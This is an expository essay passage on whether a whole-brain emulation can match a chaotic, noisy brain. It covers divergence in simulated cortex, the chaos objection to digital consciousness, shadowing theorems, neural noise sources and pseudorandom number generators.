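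To find out whether the network would also amplify a disturbance without ongoing noise, they restarted it with the same sequence of random numbers in both runs, so every chance event had the same outcome unless something else changed it. In one test they added a single spike to one neuron, and in another they gave all the neurons a current pulse of one picoampere, a trillionth of an ampere, for 0.1 ms. They chose a pulse near the limit of what the simulator could resolve, which makes it a good stand-in for a numerical error. The pulse altered the spike times of only about 108 neurons, mostly by less than 0.05 ms, and added or removed spikes in about three.

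| Difference between the two runs | Result |
|---|---|
| All noise sources | Voltages more than half diverged within 20 ms |
| Synaptic noise only | About as fast |
| Ion-channel noise only | Much slower, but almost as far in the end |
| Noisy current only | Much slower, but almost as far in the end |
| One extra spike, same random numbers | Fast, though slower than with all noise sources |
| Tiny current pulse, same random numbers | Eventually a similar divergence |

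The fixed random numbers could have exaggerated the effect of the extra spike. Each synapse takes the next number from its list when a spike arrives, so one extra spike shifts the list and can change whether later spikes are transmitted. Nolte and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with synapses that use no random numbers, and the divergence was similar. They also removed the feedback between neurons by giving each neuron spikes recorded from an earlier run. The extra spike and the tiny pulse then caused only small disturbances that soon faded, so the amplification comes from the network.

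Noise from the synapses determined how fast the simulated activity diverged. Another source of noise would have to move the voltage at the cell body by about 1 mV to speed up the divergence noticeably. Rounding errors in single or double precision are far too small by that standard to matter beside the synaptic noise. Simulating a larger piece of cortex, with about 220,000 neurons, hardly changed the speed of divergence. The model omits some things that could affect the result, including direct electrical junctions between neurons and most ion-channel noise.

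### What sensory input holds in place

Those tests used spontaneous activity. When Nolte and colleagues fed the model spike trains recorded in the thalamus of rats during whisker movements, repeated runs were more alike. The average correlation between the voltages in independent runs ranged from about 0.1 to 0.4, and a small group of neurons fired at almost exactly the same times in every run. Runs restarted from the same state still drifted apart about as quickly as before, but they stopped diverging once they were only as similar as independent runs with that input.

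The thalamus supplied only 7% of the connections to neurons in layer 4 of the cortex, and even fewer to the deeper layers. To see whether these connections alone explained the reliable timing, the team kept the thalamic input but replaced the spikes from the rest of the network with a recording of spontaneous activity. Most neurons then stopped spiking at reliable times. So the network that amplifies small differences can also spread a precisely timed signal. *Chaos and reliability in balanced spiking networks with temporal drive* (2012) similarly reports that, in a simpler model, strongly chaotic networks with a changing input had intermittent periods of sharply timed spikes.

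Recordings from living animals support this. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (Hires, Gutnisky et al., 2015) found that in mice feeling objects with their whiskers, more than 70% of the spikes of excitatory layer 4 neurons came within windows of a few milliseconds after a touch. The number of spikes per touch often varied as little as is mathematically possible for whole numbers. An emulation that received exactly the same sensory input as the original person would therefore keep some of its activity in step with the original brain, mostly where the input was strong. It would drift where activity depended more on what the brain was already doing.

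### Networks in which small errors die out

Some simulated networks do not amplify tiny errors. Monteforte and Wolf (2012), in *Dynamic Flux Tubes Form Reservoirs of Stability in Neuronal Circuits*, studied randomly connected networks of inhibitory integrate-and-fire neurons. The neurons fired irregularly, much like those in the cortex, but every Lyapunov exponent was negative except the zero exponent for a shift in time, so tiny differences between two copies disappeared. However, preventing a single spike from reaching its targets typically sent the network along a different path.

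They explained this with what they call flux tubes. Each trajectory runs down the middle of a narrow tube in the space of possible states. If the state is still inside the tube after an error, it returns to the original trajectory. An error that pushes the state out of the tube moves it into another one, and neighbouring tubes separate exponentially. *Reservoirs of Stability* (Monteforte and Wolf, 2011), an earlier version of the work, gives the rates. With many connections per neuron, small errors shrink by a factor of e in roughly the neuron's membrane time constant, which is 10 ms in this model. Larger errors grow at a rate of about 0.9 times the number of inputs per neuron times the average firing rate. With 100 inputs and one spike per second, they grow by a factor of e every 11 ms, close to the illustrative figure. With 1,000 inputs and ten spikes per second, they grow that much every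 0.11 ms.

In such a network, extra precision can kethe simulation on the exact trajectory indefinitely, rather than just delay its divergence by a few milliseconds. This requires every numerical error to stay inside the tube, where errors die out. Double-precision rounding errors might be small enough for this in a modest network, but the errors from moving every spike to a 0.1 ms grid probably would not be. Larger networks have narrower tubes, with a width inversely proportional to the square root of the number of neurons. At the same number of inputs per neuron, tubes in a network of 86 billion neurons would be about 3,000 times narrower than in one of 10,000.

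The stability also depends on the integrate-and-fire model's instantaneous spikes. When a real neuron starts to spike, its voltage rises by itself over a short period, and an input that arrives during the rise can shift the spike's timing considerably. Monteforte and Wolf (2010), in *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State*, had already simulated networks of neurons with such a rise and found them chaotic in the ordinary sense, with positive Lyapunov exponents. Neurons were most sensitive when they were close to spiking.

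As networks of this kind grew, the range of exponents stayed the same, so the number of directions in which errors grow rose in proportion to the number of neurons. Increasing the network's size therefore did not average the errors away. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) derives the same proportionality mathematically for large random networks whose neurons have smoothly varying firing rates instead of spikes. Those networks are chaotic only if their connections are strong enough.

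Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024), in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, connected the stable and chaotic cases with a model neuron whose take-off can be made more or less abrupt. As the take-off became more abrupt, the largest exponent rose, then fell because each neuron spent so little time taking off that inputs rarely arrived during it. A sufficiently abrupt take-off made the network stable, unless excitation was strong enough to keep it chaotic at any abruptness. The abruptness needed for stability grew with the square root of the number of neurons. The largest exponent also rose and then fell in a more realistic model of a column of cortex with 77,169 neurons.

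Engelken and colleagues think real cortical neurons lie in between, in a regime they call sparse chaos. The network stays nearly stable for long periods between short bursts in which a few neurons strongly amplify differences. If they are right, the average growth rate is a poor guide to how fast an error grows at any particular moment. A rounding error might barely grow for a while, then grow suddenly when one neuron receives a spike at a critical time.

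### When the extra activity fades

Recordings from animals seem at first to contradict the idea that the cortex amplifies disturbances. In *Between Perfectly Critical and Fully Irregular*, Wilting and Priesemann (2019) analysed spikes from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, the visual cortex of cats and the hippocampus of rats. They estimated how many further spikes one extra spike triggers on average in the next 4 ms, correcting for electrodes picking up only a tiny fraction of the neurons. The median was 0.98. Since each generation of extra spikes is slightly smaller than the last, the disturbance dies out, typically over 100 ms to 2 s. One extra spike would lead to about 50 spikes in total, including itself (1/(1 − 0.98) = 50).

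But this method counts spikes without regard to which neurons fire them. If an error makes one neuron fire instead of another, the count stays the same even though the network's state has changed. When Monteforte and Wolf suppressed one spike in the flux-tube networks, one extra spike occurred elsewhere almost immediately, and the average firing rate barely changed. The pattern of activity across the neurons still diverged completely. So the recordings are good evidence that the amount of activity recovers from a small disturbance, but they don't show whether the brain returns to the same trajectory.

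A network's sensitivity to small disturbances also depends on its wiring. Bachmann, Tetzlaff and colleagues (2020), in *Firing rate homeostasis counteracts changes in stability of recurrent neural networks*, removed connections between excitatory neurons to imitate Alzheimer's disease, and the network became less sensitive. Strengthening the remaining connections until the firing rate recovered restored the sensitivity. An emulation could therefore get the growth rate of errors wrong, for example if its number format capped the strength of the strongest connections.

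### Would a brain repeat its own trajectory?

If the brain is chaotic, an emulation could not follow the original brain's exact path for long. Even with a perfect scan, numerical errors would probably separate the two within about a second, and more precise arithmetic would delay this only slightly. A program can repeat its own path if it starts from the same state with the same random seed and does every calculation in the same order. Nolte and colleagues relied on this for their tests with fixed random numbers.

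A living brain almost certainly could not repeat its activity exactly. In the simulated patch of cortex, each pair of runs began with identical voltages, channels and synapses, but chance events at the synapses made the runs diverge within tens of milliseconds. In real tissue, these events depend on the thermal motion of small numbers of molecules. If physics is deterministic at that level, a brain restored to the same state down to the last molecule might repeat itself. But an emulation would not record every molecule, and the same starting state of neurons and synapses can lead to many different futures.

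The evidence leaves some room for doubt because it comes from a model whose designers added the noise. They matched it to measurements from brain slices and adjusted transmitter release to the lower rates estimated for living animals. The brain could repeat the same activity only if the real noise were far weaker than those measurements suggest, or if living networks were far more stable than the model. Even the flux-tube networks would not be stable enough, because they can be pushed into another tube if a single synapse fails, and synapses in the cortex fail all the time.

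At the illustrative rate, double-precision rounding errors take about 370 ms to make a simulation diverge completely from its original course. The noise in Nolte's model caused more than half that much divergence in 20 ms. A good emulation would therefore diverge from the exact solution of its own equations much more slowly than a brain would diverge from a second run of itself. Its builders could reasonably aim for the same range of trajectories as the original brain, each about as likely as before. Whether losing the particular trajectory could matter for consciousness is a separate question, but the brain's own noise makes matching that trajectory an unreasonable test of numerical accuracy.

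Accuracy still matters for the range of trajectories a simulated brain can follow. *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* (Boerlin and Denève, 2011) describes a model network in which many different spike patterns can carry the same information. The network's exact spikes depend sensitively on its starting state, but the information the population represents is robust even to strong noise. Chaotic divergence could replace one of these patterns with another without changing the information. But a systematic error, such as a voltage that sticks or a rhythm that the time grid creates, can make the network produce patterns that the original brain would never produce.

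## Does a simulation lose consciousness when it diverges from the original brain?

An emulation would soon diverge from the original brain's behavior, but so would the brain itself if someone could restart it from the same state. Some critics of machine consciousness still think the divergence matters, because they believe that chaos is part of what makes a brain conscious and that a digital computer cannot have the right kind of chaos.

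### The objection from chaos

Both sides accept that a computer with finite precision cannot follow a chaotic trajectory for long. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) lists unbounded sensitivity to starting conditions among the things outside Turing computation, the rule-based handling of symbols that digital computers perform. He writes that computers can approximate some of these processes, but generally not exactly.

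A stronger version of the objection concerns how computers handle physical noise. The voltages in a computer's circuits constantly fluctuate slightly, and the circuits keep pulling them back to a clean 0 or 1. Seth describes this continual error correction as a drawback of having software that gives the same result on any hardware. A physical disturbance too small to flip a bit has no effect on the simulated neurons, whereas in a brain the effects of one synapse failing can grow until they change what the person does next.

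Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that human intelligence comes from a complex system that nobody can model adequately. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025), Landgrebe and Smith also hold that consciousness needs chaotic coupling between brain, body and environment, which digital systems cannot provide because engineers design them to suppress chaos. Campero and colleagues class this as an objection that would make digital consciousness impossible, not just unlikely, and as one about what a system can do rather than how it does it or what it is made of. On that reading, a digital brain would respond to the world differently from a living one, and observers could in principle detect the difference.

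The 2026 essay is about intelligence, and its argument depends more on missing knowledge than on arithmetic. Landgrebe and Smith claim that nobody can obtain a complex system's equations and starting state, not that its behaviour would be uncomputable for someone who knew them. A full quantum description of a brain would have to cover roughly 10^26 interacting particles. If we assume a complete scan, that difficulty is set aside and the claim about chaos remains.

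Computer hardware suppresses chaos, but the numbers in a program can be as sensitive to small changes as the weather. Turing (1950) wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that in the physical world, moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. He held that this cannot happen in a discrete-state machine, which jumps between clearly distinct states. In the simulated cortex of Nolte and colleagues, however, the equations amplified a barely resolvable pulse even though the hardware kept every bit intact.

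A simulated brain can be chaotic, but a difference smaller than the last stored digit cannot grow, because the program cannot represent it. A critic can still say that a living brain is sensitive to changes in single molecules, while an emulation's sensitivity is limited by the number of digits an engineer chose to store.

### The reply from noise

Turing also gave an early version of the standard reply. The objection he considered was that no discrete machine could mimic the nervous system, because the nervous system is continuous and a small error in the size of an incoming nerve impulse may make a large difference to the outgoing one. He answered with the example of a differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answer, but it could give the right sort of answer. If it were asked for the value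 of π, it might choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 5%, 15%, 55%, 19% and 6%. These answers average 3.1406 and vary about as much as an imprecise machine's would, so an interrogator would find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart.

Turing's argument covers only behaviour. He replaced the question of whether machines can think with whether they could pass as human in conversation, so he was not concerned with differences that an interrogator could not use to identify the machine.

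Chalmers (2012, written in 1993) applies the same reply to experience in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*. He grants that chaos can amplify microscopic differences, but finds it implausible that a mental process could need the tenth decimal place of some quantity to work correctly, because background noise would destroy such precision in any living system. He argues that a discrete simulation may not do what the brain does on a given occasion, but it will do something the brain might have done "had background noise been a little different".

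Chalmers links behaviour to experience with a separate argument that experience depends only on a system's causal organization, the pattern in which its parts affect one another. In his thought experiment, a silicon circuit sits beside a piece of someone's brain and does exactly the same job, and a switch passes control between them. If experience depended on the material, flipping the switch might turn a red experience into a blue one. But the person could not notice the change, because the brain processes involved in noticing would work as before. He considers such an unnoticeable change absurd. If he is right, an emulation has to share the brain's causal organization, and the argument from noise can be used to judge how closely the two must match.

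Chalmers's definition of organization strengthens the argument from noise. On his account, a physical system implements a computation only if being in one state reliably causes it to enter the next. If a neuron's voltage jitters by 1 mV, a voltage specified to ten decimal places does not reliably lead to any particular next voltage. The brain therefore implements no such computation at that level of precision, so an emulation has no need to reproduce one. The brain does have a set of probabilities for what happens next, and Chalmers says that simple changes would extend his account to probabilistic systems. An emulation that gets those probabilities right would share the brain's organization, whichever of the possible outcomes occurred.

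### How many bits reach the noise floor

Sandberg and Bostrom concede that on a strict definition nobody can simulate a chaotic system, and that even three neurons can form one. Their softer standard, an error smaller than the brain's noise, needs a way to compare the two. For a signal stored in M bits, they give the ratio of signal to rounding error as approximately

20 × log₁₀(2^M) decibels

Eight bits distinguish 256 levels, a range of 48 decibels, and 16 bits distinguish 65,536 levels, a range of 96 decibels, where every 20 decibels is a factor of ten. Sandberg and Bostrom compare these ranges with electrical recordings from brain tissue, where the signals are around a millivolt and the background noise is tens of microvolts. A signal of 1 mV against noise of 0.02 mV is a ratio of 50, or 34 decibels, so by this measure eight bits are finer than the noise.

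Whether rounding errors in a single neuron's voltage are smaller than its noise depends on which noise one counts. Over a 100 mV range, eight bits leave gaps of 0.39 mV between stored voltages, and 16 bits leave gaps of 0.0015 mV. Both are smaller than the roughly 1 mV at which extra noise would noticeably speed up divergence in the model of Nolte and colleagues. Thermal noise is much smaller. Sandberg and Bostrom put thermal energy at about 4.2 × 10^-21 joules, which would make the voltage of a cell with an ordinary capacitance of 100 picofarads jitter by about 0.0065 mV. Only the 16-bit gaps are smaller than this.

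But the formula assumes that rounding errors are spread evenly, like noise, and it describes the storing of a signal, not the updating of a voltage 10,000 times a second. With 0.1 ms steps and a 20 ms time constant, voltages can get stuck as in the earlier examples:

| Bits | Signal-to-error ratio | Gap between stored voltages | Distance from rest at which the leak stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48 dB | 0.39 mV | 39 mV |
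| 16 | 96 dB | 0.0015 mV | 0.15 mV |

Neurons usually fire long before they are 39 mV above rest, so these eight-bit neurons would never leak between spikes. They do not work as neurons, even though their rounding errors are smaller than the synaptic noise. An engineer therefore has to check both the size of an error and its effect over many steps.

### Weather and climate

Two copies of a chaotic system that have diverged completely still move over the same attractor. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) use this to answer the chaos objection in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*. Tiny numerical differences soon ruin a weather forecast, but computer models still capture the size and speed of hurricanes and the way they form. Digital computers may likewise capture what matters for consciousness without following the brain's exact path. Klatzmann and Doerig accept that digital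 computers may fail to capture it, but ask for arguments and experiments showing that they do fail.

An emulation that diverges from the original brain has different thoughts at particular moments, but it can still tend to think, feel and react as that brain does, just as a simulation can get a particular day's weather wrong and the climate right. There is no obvious reason why having different thoughts should affect whether the emulation has any experience at all. If a few of a person's synapses had released transmitter slightly differently this morning, she would have had somewhat different thoughts but been just as conscious.

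Klatzmann and Doerig ask why chaos should be crucial for consciousness when it is not crucial for the formation of hurricanes. They suggest that a testable answer could be, for example, that a brain is conscious when, and only when, it is at the right location on its attractor. Even if that were true, divergence would do no harm as long as the emulation visited the same locations about as often as the brain. It would lose consciousness at different moments from the original.

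The analogy has a weakness, because climate statistics are averages over long periods, and Landgrebe and Smith deny that such averages describe living systems. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many separate runs, and they hold that human intelligence and its environment are not ergodic. They give the example of a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average wealth of many players grows by 5% per round, but the typical player loses about 5% per round. After 100 rounds, the average is about 130 times the starting wealth, while the typical player has about half a percent of it left.

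A brain that learns is more like the gambler than like the climate, because its experiences change it permanently. A better standard than matching long-run averages is that an emulation should move from each state to the possible next states with the same probabilities as the brain. In the gamble, a program with the right two factors and the right probabilities will reproduce the whole spread of fortunes, without any assumption of ergodicity. Non-ergodicity makes it hard to learn a system's rules from past data, which is Landgrebe and Smith's complaint about machine learning, but a computer can still run rules that someone already knows. Non-ergodicity does make small errors in the rules matter more. If the program used a factor of 0.61 instead of 0.6, the typical player would have more than twice as much money after 100 rounds as in the original gamble.

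### What shadowing guarantees

The shadowing lemma applies to single trajectories instead of averages. *Shadowing Lemma and Chaotic Orbit Determination* (2015) states it for pseudotrajectories, which are sequences of states where each step may be wrong by up to a small amount δ, as when a computer rounds. Under the right conditions, for any distance ε, however small, there is a δ such that every pseudotrajectory with errors below δ stays within ε of some true trajectory.

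This may seem impossible when errors grow exponentially, but the doubling map shows how it works. Call the computed values p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, and suppose that the computer doubles each value and then makes an error of e₁ on the first step, e₂ on the second, and so on. Now start a true trajectory not at p₀ but at

y₀ = p₀ + e₁/2 + e₂/4 + e₃/8 + …

The first doubling turns e₁/2 into e₁, the error the computer makes on that step. After two doublings, e₂/4 has become e₂, the error on the second step, and so on for every later step. If no error exceeds δ, the starting point moves by at most δ × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = δ, and the two trajectories are never more than δ apart. Because doubling makes small differences grow, a tiny change to the starting point can make up for all the later errors.

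*Revisiting Hammel et al. (1987)* (2016) cites a classic result for the logistic map, x → rx(1 − x). With r = 3.8 and a starting value of 0.4, a true trajectory "shadows" the computed one, staying within 0.00000001 of it for ten million steps. The true trajectory that starts at exactly 0.4 would diverge from the computed one within about a hundred steps. Where shadowing holds, averages along the computed trajectory are also close to averages along a true one, as *Probabilistic Properties of Delay Differential Equations* (2019) explains. For an emulation, shadowing would mean that the computed run is almost exactly what the same model would have done, without numerical error, from a very slightly different starting state.

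The lemma applies only to hyperbolic systems, in which every direction of change either stretches or shrinks small differences, and the number of stretching directions is the same everywhere on the attractor. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science* (2020), most chaotic attractors of physical interest are not hyperbolic. If the number of stretching directions varies, a true trajectory may shadow the computed one only very briefly before the two behave completely differently. *Unstable dimension variability and synchronization of chaotic systems* describes one sign of this problem, a growth rate of small differences that swings between positive and negative when measured over short periods. The sparse chaos that Engelken and colleagues expect in the cortex, with long, nearly stable periods between bursts of growth, looks similar, but the similarity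 alone doesn't prove that the cortex has this problem.

Spikes are another obstacle, because the classical lemma assumes smooth dynamics and an integrate-and-fire neuron jumps whenever it resets. *About the Shadowing Theorem for piecewise smooth vector fields with sliding motion* (Carvalho, 2026) proves a version for systems whose rules change abruptly at a boundary, though only for finite times and under a special assumption. It does not directly cover integrate-and-fire neurons, because a spike reset abruptly changes the state and not just the rule. The paper also shows that in the systems it does cover, a single true trajectory can shadow any number of different computed ones, so having a shadow is little evidence that a computed trajectory is typical.

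Shadowing, in which an exact trajectory stays close to the computed one, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good simulation. *Heterogeneity of the Attractor of the Lorenz '96 Model* (2023) finds that the number of stretching directions varies in the simplified atmospheric model that Klöwer and colleagues used. Such variation can prevent shadowing, yet Klöwer and colleagues got virtually the same long-run statistics in half precision as in double. In the doubling map, an exact trajectory shadows every computed one, but the computed average is still wrong.

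Shadowing matters even less in a noisy system, where every step includes a random push. If the rounding error is much smaller than a typical push, the system could have taken the computed step with a slightly different push. This holds whether or not the system is hyperbolic.

### A theorem that depends on its assumption

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to specify what a simulation has to preserve. They describe a system by its causal-computational structure, which covers how its internal states change and how they would respond to every relevant intervention. If consciousness depends only on this structure, two systems with identical structures have the same conscious properties. No emulation will match a brain exactly, so they add an approximate version of this principle.

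It needs two measures: d_K for how much two systems differ in structure, and d_Q for how much they differ in consciousness. Kanai and Ma assume that consciousness is stable, meaning that there is some fixed number L for which

d_Q ≤ L × d_K

According to the theorem, if the structures of the brain and the emulation differ by less than ε, their conscious properties differ by less than L × ε. The whole proof is "Immediate from the stability assumption", since the only remaining step is to replace d_K with ε.

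The conclusion therefore depends entirely on the assumption. If L is 2, a structural difference of 0.01 keeps the difference in consciousness below 0.02. If L is a million, the same structural difference gives a limit of 10,000, which might permit any difference in consciousness. Nobody knows the value of L or has a scale on which to measure it. If consciousness switches on abruptly at some threshold, no value of L will work there, because two systems on either side of the threshold could be arbitrarily similar while only one was conscious. The theorem would then apply only to systems that stay away from the threshold, and one would already have to know that the emulation was one of them.

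The choice of the measure d_K also determines whether the chaos objection succeeds. If d_K compares exact trajectories, the brain and the emulation are far apart within a second. If it compares transition probabilities or attractors, both of which Kanai and Ma list as options, the two may stay close indefinitely. Kanai and Ma accept that if microphysical differences can have large effects on experience, the measure has to include the microphysical variables. They present the framework as a way to make critics specify what a simulation lacks, and they acknowledge that their exact theorem follows almost immediately from the definitions. They have worked out the mathematics only for deterministic systems with finitely many states and discrete time, whereas the brain is noisy and continuous.

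### Where the reply from noise fails

The reply covers only errors that the brain's own noise could have produced, which excludes systematic ones. For example, a neuron with a 20 ms time constant might be simulated in 0.1 ms steps, with an error of 0.01 mV per step. If its voltage naturally jitters by about 1 mV, each error is a hundred times smaller than the jitter. When the errors are random in direction, the neuron's leak, which removes 1/200 of any deviation per step, keeps the accumulated error to about 0.1 mV. When they always point upwards, the voltage climbs until it settles 2 mV too high. This is a large shift in the fly model, where rest and threshold are only 7 mV apart. Natural noise might briefly raise one neuron's voltage by 2 mV, but it would not keep every neuron's voltage that high for a lifetime.

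Other errors change the attractor itself. The logistic map behaves irregularly when its parameter r is just below 3.8284, and settles into a cycle of three repeating values when r is just above. If a program is meant to use r = 3.829, half precision rounds it to 3.828125, an error of about 0.02%, and the program produces irregular bursts where the true system repeats a steady cycle. Some brain circuits may sit near boundaries of this kind, for instance between normal activity and a seizure. An emulation that crossed one would differ from the brain in its long-term patterns of activity as well as its moment-to-moment details, and adding realistic noise would not correct the constant that caused the change. Ye's cruder number format, which eliminated most of the spikes in the fly model, did comparable damage to a whole network.

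Experience might also depend on detail below the noise floor. Noise can stop the tenth decimal place of a voltage from affecting what a person does, but the voltage still has an exact value, and a critic could hold that experience depends on it. Chalmers allows that his view would be false if our cognitive capacities depended essentially on infinite precision. The critic's claim is stranger, because it concerns detail that affects no capacity. It implies that everyone's experience varies with the thermal jitter in their cells and that nobody could ever report the variation. Klatzmann and Doerig argue that nobody could test such a view, since all evidence about consciousness ultimately rests on reports and other behaviour, though they add that it could still be true.

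Seth raises a more tractable doubt, which is that evolved brains may partly or wholly lack the separation of levels that engineers build into computers so that programmers can ignore the transistors. He cites a study in which some spikes appear to protect neurons from a build-up of damaging metabolic by-products. A modeller who left out the chemistry might take such spikes for noise and replace them with random ones at the same average rate. The emulation would then have the right amount of noise but lack a connection between the cell's chemistry and its signals. Seth points to recently developed measures of how far one level of a system can be predicted without information about the level below. If they showed that spikes and voltages do not form a self-contained level in the brain, an emulation would need a finer model that reproduced some of what had counted as noise.

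## Can pseudorandom numbers stand in for the brain's noise?

Because the brain is noisy, an emulation doesn't have to follow one exact trajectory, provided it has suitable noise too. A digital processor has to compute that noise. Leaving it out or giving it the wrong statistics may change what the simulated brain does. Even noise with the right statistics is open to the objection that it comes from a formula and not from chance.

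### Where the noise comes from

Most of the brain's noise comes from synapses. *A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding* ranks synaptic input as a neuron's largest source of noise and ion channels as the second largest. According to *Noisy Synaptic Conductance*, synapses in the central nervous system release transmitter for 20% to 80% of incoming spikes on average, and experiments in living animals point to the low end. If ten synapses each receive one spike and release transmitter half the time, the receiving neuron gets five releases on average, but three or seven are common. The response to a single packet of transmitter, which holds about 2,000 molecules, also typically varies by 20% or more.

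An ion channel is a single protein that snaps between open and closed shapes in under a microsecond. Thermal agitation drives the changes, as *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels* explains, so the voltage sets only the odds that a channel is open. In a large group of channels the randomness partly averages out. White, Rubinstein and Kay, in *Channel noise in neurons*, give the size of the fluctuations relative to the average current:

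CV = √((1 − p) / (N × p))

N is the number of channels and p is the chance that each one is open. With 10,000 channels that are each open 1% of the time, the current typically fluctuates by 10%, and with a million such channels, by 1%. Channel noise therefore matters most where few channels are open, as in thin axons or near the spike threshold. In axons thinner than 0.3 micrometres, one sodium channel that opens by chance can set off a spike without any input. Many local connections in the cortex are about that thin.

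### What a brain loses without noise

Noise can help a neuron detect a signal that is too weak to make it fire. Suppose a neuron's threshold is 7 mV above rest and its input slowly swings the voltage between 1 mV and 5 mV above rest. Without noise it never fires, and the rest of the brain learns nothing about the input. Adding noise with a bell-curve distribution gives these chances of being above threshold at any moment:

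| Typical size of noise | When the input is strongest | When the input is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 mV | 0.003% | practically 0% |
| 2 mV | 16% | 0.1% |
| 20 mV | 46% | 38% |

With 2 mV of noise, the neuron fires almost only when the input is strong, but with 20 mV it fires nearly as often when the input is weak, so its spikes carry little information about the signal. The benefit of moderate noise is called stochastic resonance. Experimenters have found it in crayfish touch receptors, the electric sense of paddlefish, and human balance.

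Some rhythms also depend on noise. Stellate cells in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the input to the hippocampus, show voltage fluctuations of a few millivolts when they are close to firing, mostly at 4 to 12 cycles per second. White linked these fluctuations to the random opening of fewer than 10,000 sodium channels of one type (*Noise from voltage-gated ion channels may influence neuronal dynamics*). Dudman and Nolan (2009) built two versions of a model stellate cell, one in which every channel opened and closed at random and one that used the average behaviour of the same channels (*Stochastically Gating Ion Channels Enable Patterned Spike Firing*).

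At rest, the two versions had almost the same voltage (−63.13 and −63.15 mV). Just below the firing threshold, the random version fluctuated by 3 to 4 mV from peak to peak, while the averaged version did not fluctuate at all. When Dudman and Nolan raised the input current, the averaged version stayed silent up to 258 picoamperes and then fired steadily about six times a second. The random version began to fire at about 246 picoamperes, and its spikes came in clusters separated by pauses, as they do in real stellate cells. A modeller who compared the two versions only at rest would therefore have concluded that the noise could safely be left out.

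Mittal and Narayanan (2022), in *Heterogeneous stochastic bifurcations explain intrinsic oscillatory patterns in entorhinal cortical stellate cells*, add that noise keeps models of these rhythms stable, and that models without it collapse at even slight disturbances.

In a 2005 experiment, Dorval and White connected living stellate cells to a computer that calculated, moment by moment, the current that a set of sodium channels would pass, and injected that current into the cells. The cells' rhythm returned when the simulated channels opened at random, but not when the computer used the channels' average behaviour. The computer presumably used a formula to generate the random openings, as such programs normally do. If so, pseudorandom numbers have already stood in for a small part of the noise in living brain cells.

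Noise also affects what people see. In binocular rivalry, an experimenter shows each eye a different picture, such as stripes that slope left and stripes that slope right. The viewer sees one picture for a few seconds, then the other, sometimes with a mixture in between. *Dynamic properties of internal noise probed by modulating binocular rivalry* names three ingredients in successful models of this: the neurons for each picture inhibit those for the other, the winning side gradually tires, and noise makes the moment of switching unpredictable. Models that rely on tiring and have no noise switch at regular intervals, which people do not, according to *Does V1 response suppression initiate binocular rivalry?*

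An emulation without noise might therefore see the two pictures alternate at regular intervals. It would still see them, and the rivalry research provides no evidence that noise makes vision conscious. But its experience would differ from the original person's in a way it could report. Missing noise is a functional defect, so computational functionalists have as much reason to worry about it as anyone else.

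### Noise with the wrong statistics

A simulation needs the right amount of noise. *Altering brain dynamics with transcranial random noise stimulation* describes a rivalry model in which extra noise shortened the periods of mixed vision by 22%, from 1,187 to 931 milliseconds, when the pictures had low contrast, but changed them by only 1% when the contrast was high. A programmer who set the noise level with high-contrast pictures could easily miss an error that showed up at low contrast.

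The pattern of the noise matters as well as its size. To save time, programmers often replace thousands of separate channels with their average current plus noise drawn independently at each moment from a bell curve. Simulations of individual channels show that the noise should often be correlated over time and should not follow a bell curve. Groups of channels can also retain traces of past spikes for several hundred milliseconds, which affects how reliably the next spikes travel. The shortcut leaves out these effects, and better random numbers would not restore them.

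A worse mistake would be to replace a signal with noise, as a modeller might do with the protective spikes that Seth describes. Nolte and colleagues describe an opposing view that most of the cortex's variability reflects things the experimenter did not measure, such as input from elsewhere in the brain, rather than noise. One piece of evidence for this view is that cortical neurons in a dish respond very consistently when an experimenter repeatedly injects the same current. An efficiently coded message also looks random to anyone who does not know the code, and replacing it with random spikes that have the same statistics would lose the message.

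The safest approach is to add noise where it physically arises, at individual synapses and channels, and let the network produce the rest of the variability. This takes a lot of computation and requires knowing the odds of transmitter release at each synapse, which would have to come from a scan.

### How a formula imitates chance

A simple pseudorandom generator multiplies the last number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder after division. A toy version is

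x → (5x + 3) mod 16

Starting from the seed 7, the generator gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4 and then 7 again, and the sequence repeats. To simulate a synapse that releases transmitter with a probability of 25%, a program could draw a number and trigger release if it is below 4. This happens exactly four times in a full cycle of 16 draws.

The toy generator is flawed because its numbers alternate between even and odd. If a program used them for a synapse with a 50% release probability, and released transmitter on every even number, the average release rate would be right, but the synapse would never fail twice in a row. Ten successive spikes would always cause exactly five releases, though at a real synapse they might cause three or seven. Better generators scramble their numbers more thoroughly, and programmers check them with large sets of statistical tests to catch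 patterns like this one.

Every generator with a finite memory eventually repeats itself, and the number of draws before it does is its period. A human brain has several hundred trillion synapses. If each receives a spike or two per second and the program draws one number per spike, it needs about 10^15 numbers a second. A generator with a period of 2^64, about 1.8 × 10^19, would then last

1.8 × 10^19 / 10^15 ≈ 18,400 seconds

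or about five hours. With a period of 2^128 it would last about 10^16 years, nearly 800,000 times the age of the universe. Doubling the size of the generator's memory from 64 to 128 bits is enough to make the difference, so the period is not a serious obstacle.

Even the five-hour generator would not make the emulation repeat the same five hours. When the numbers repeated, the simulated brain would be in a different state, with different neurons firing, so the program would use the same numbers for different synapses. The emulation would repeat only if the generator, the brain and the input all returned to earlier states together.

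### Many generators at once

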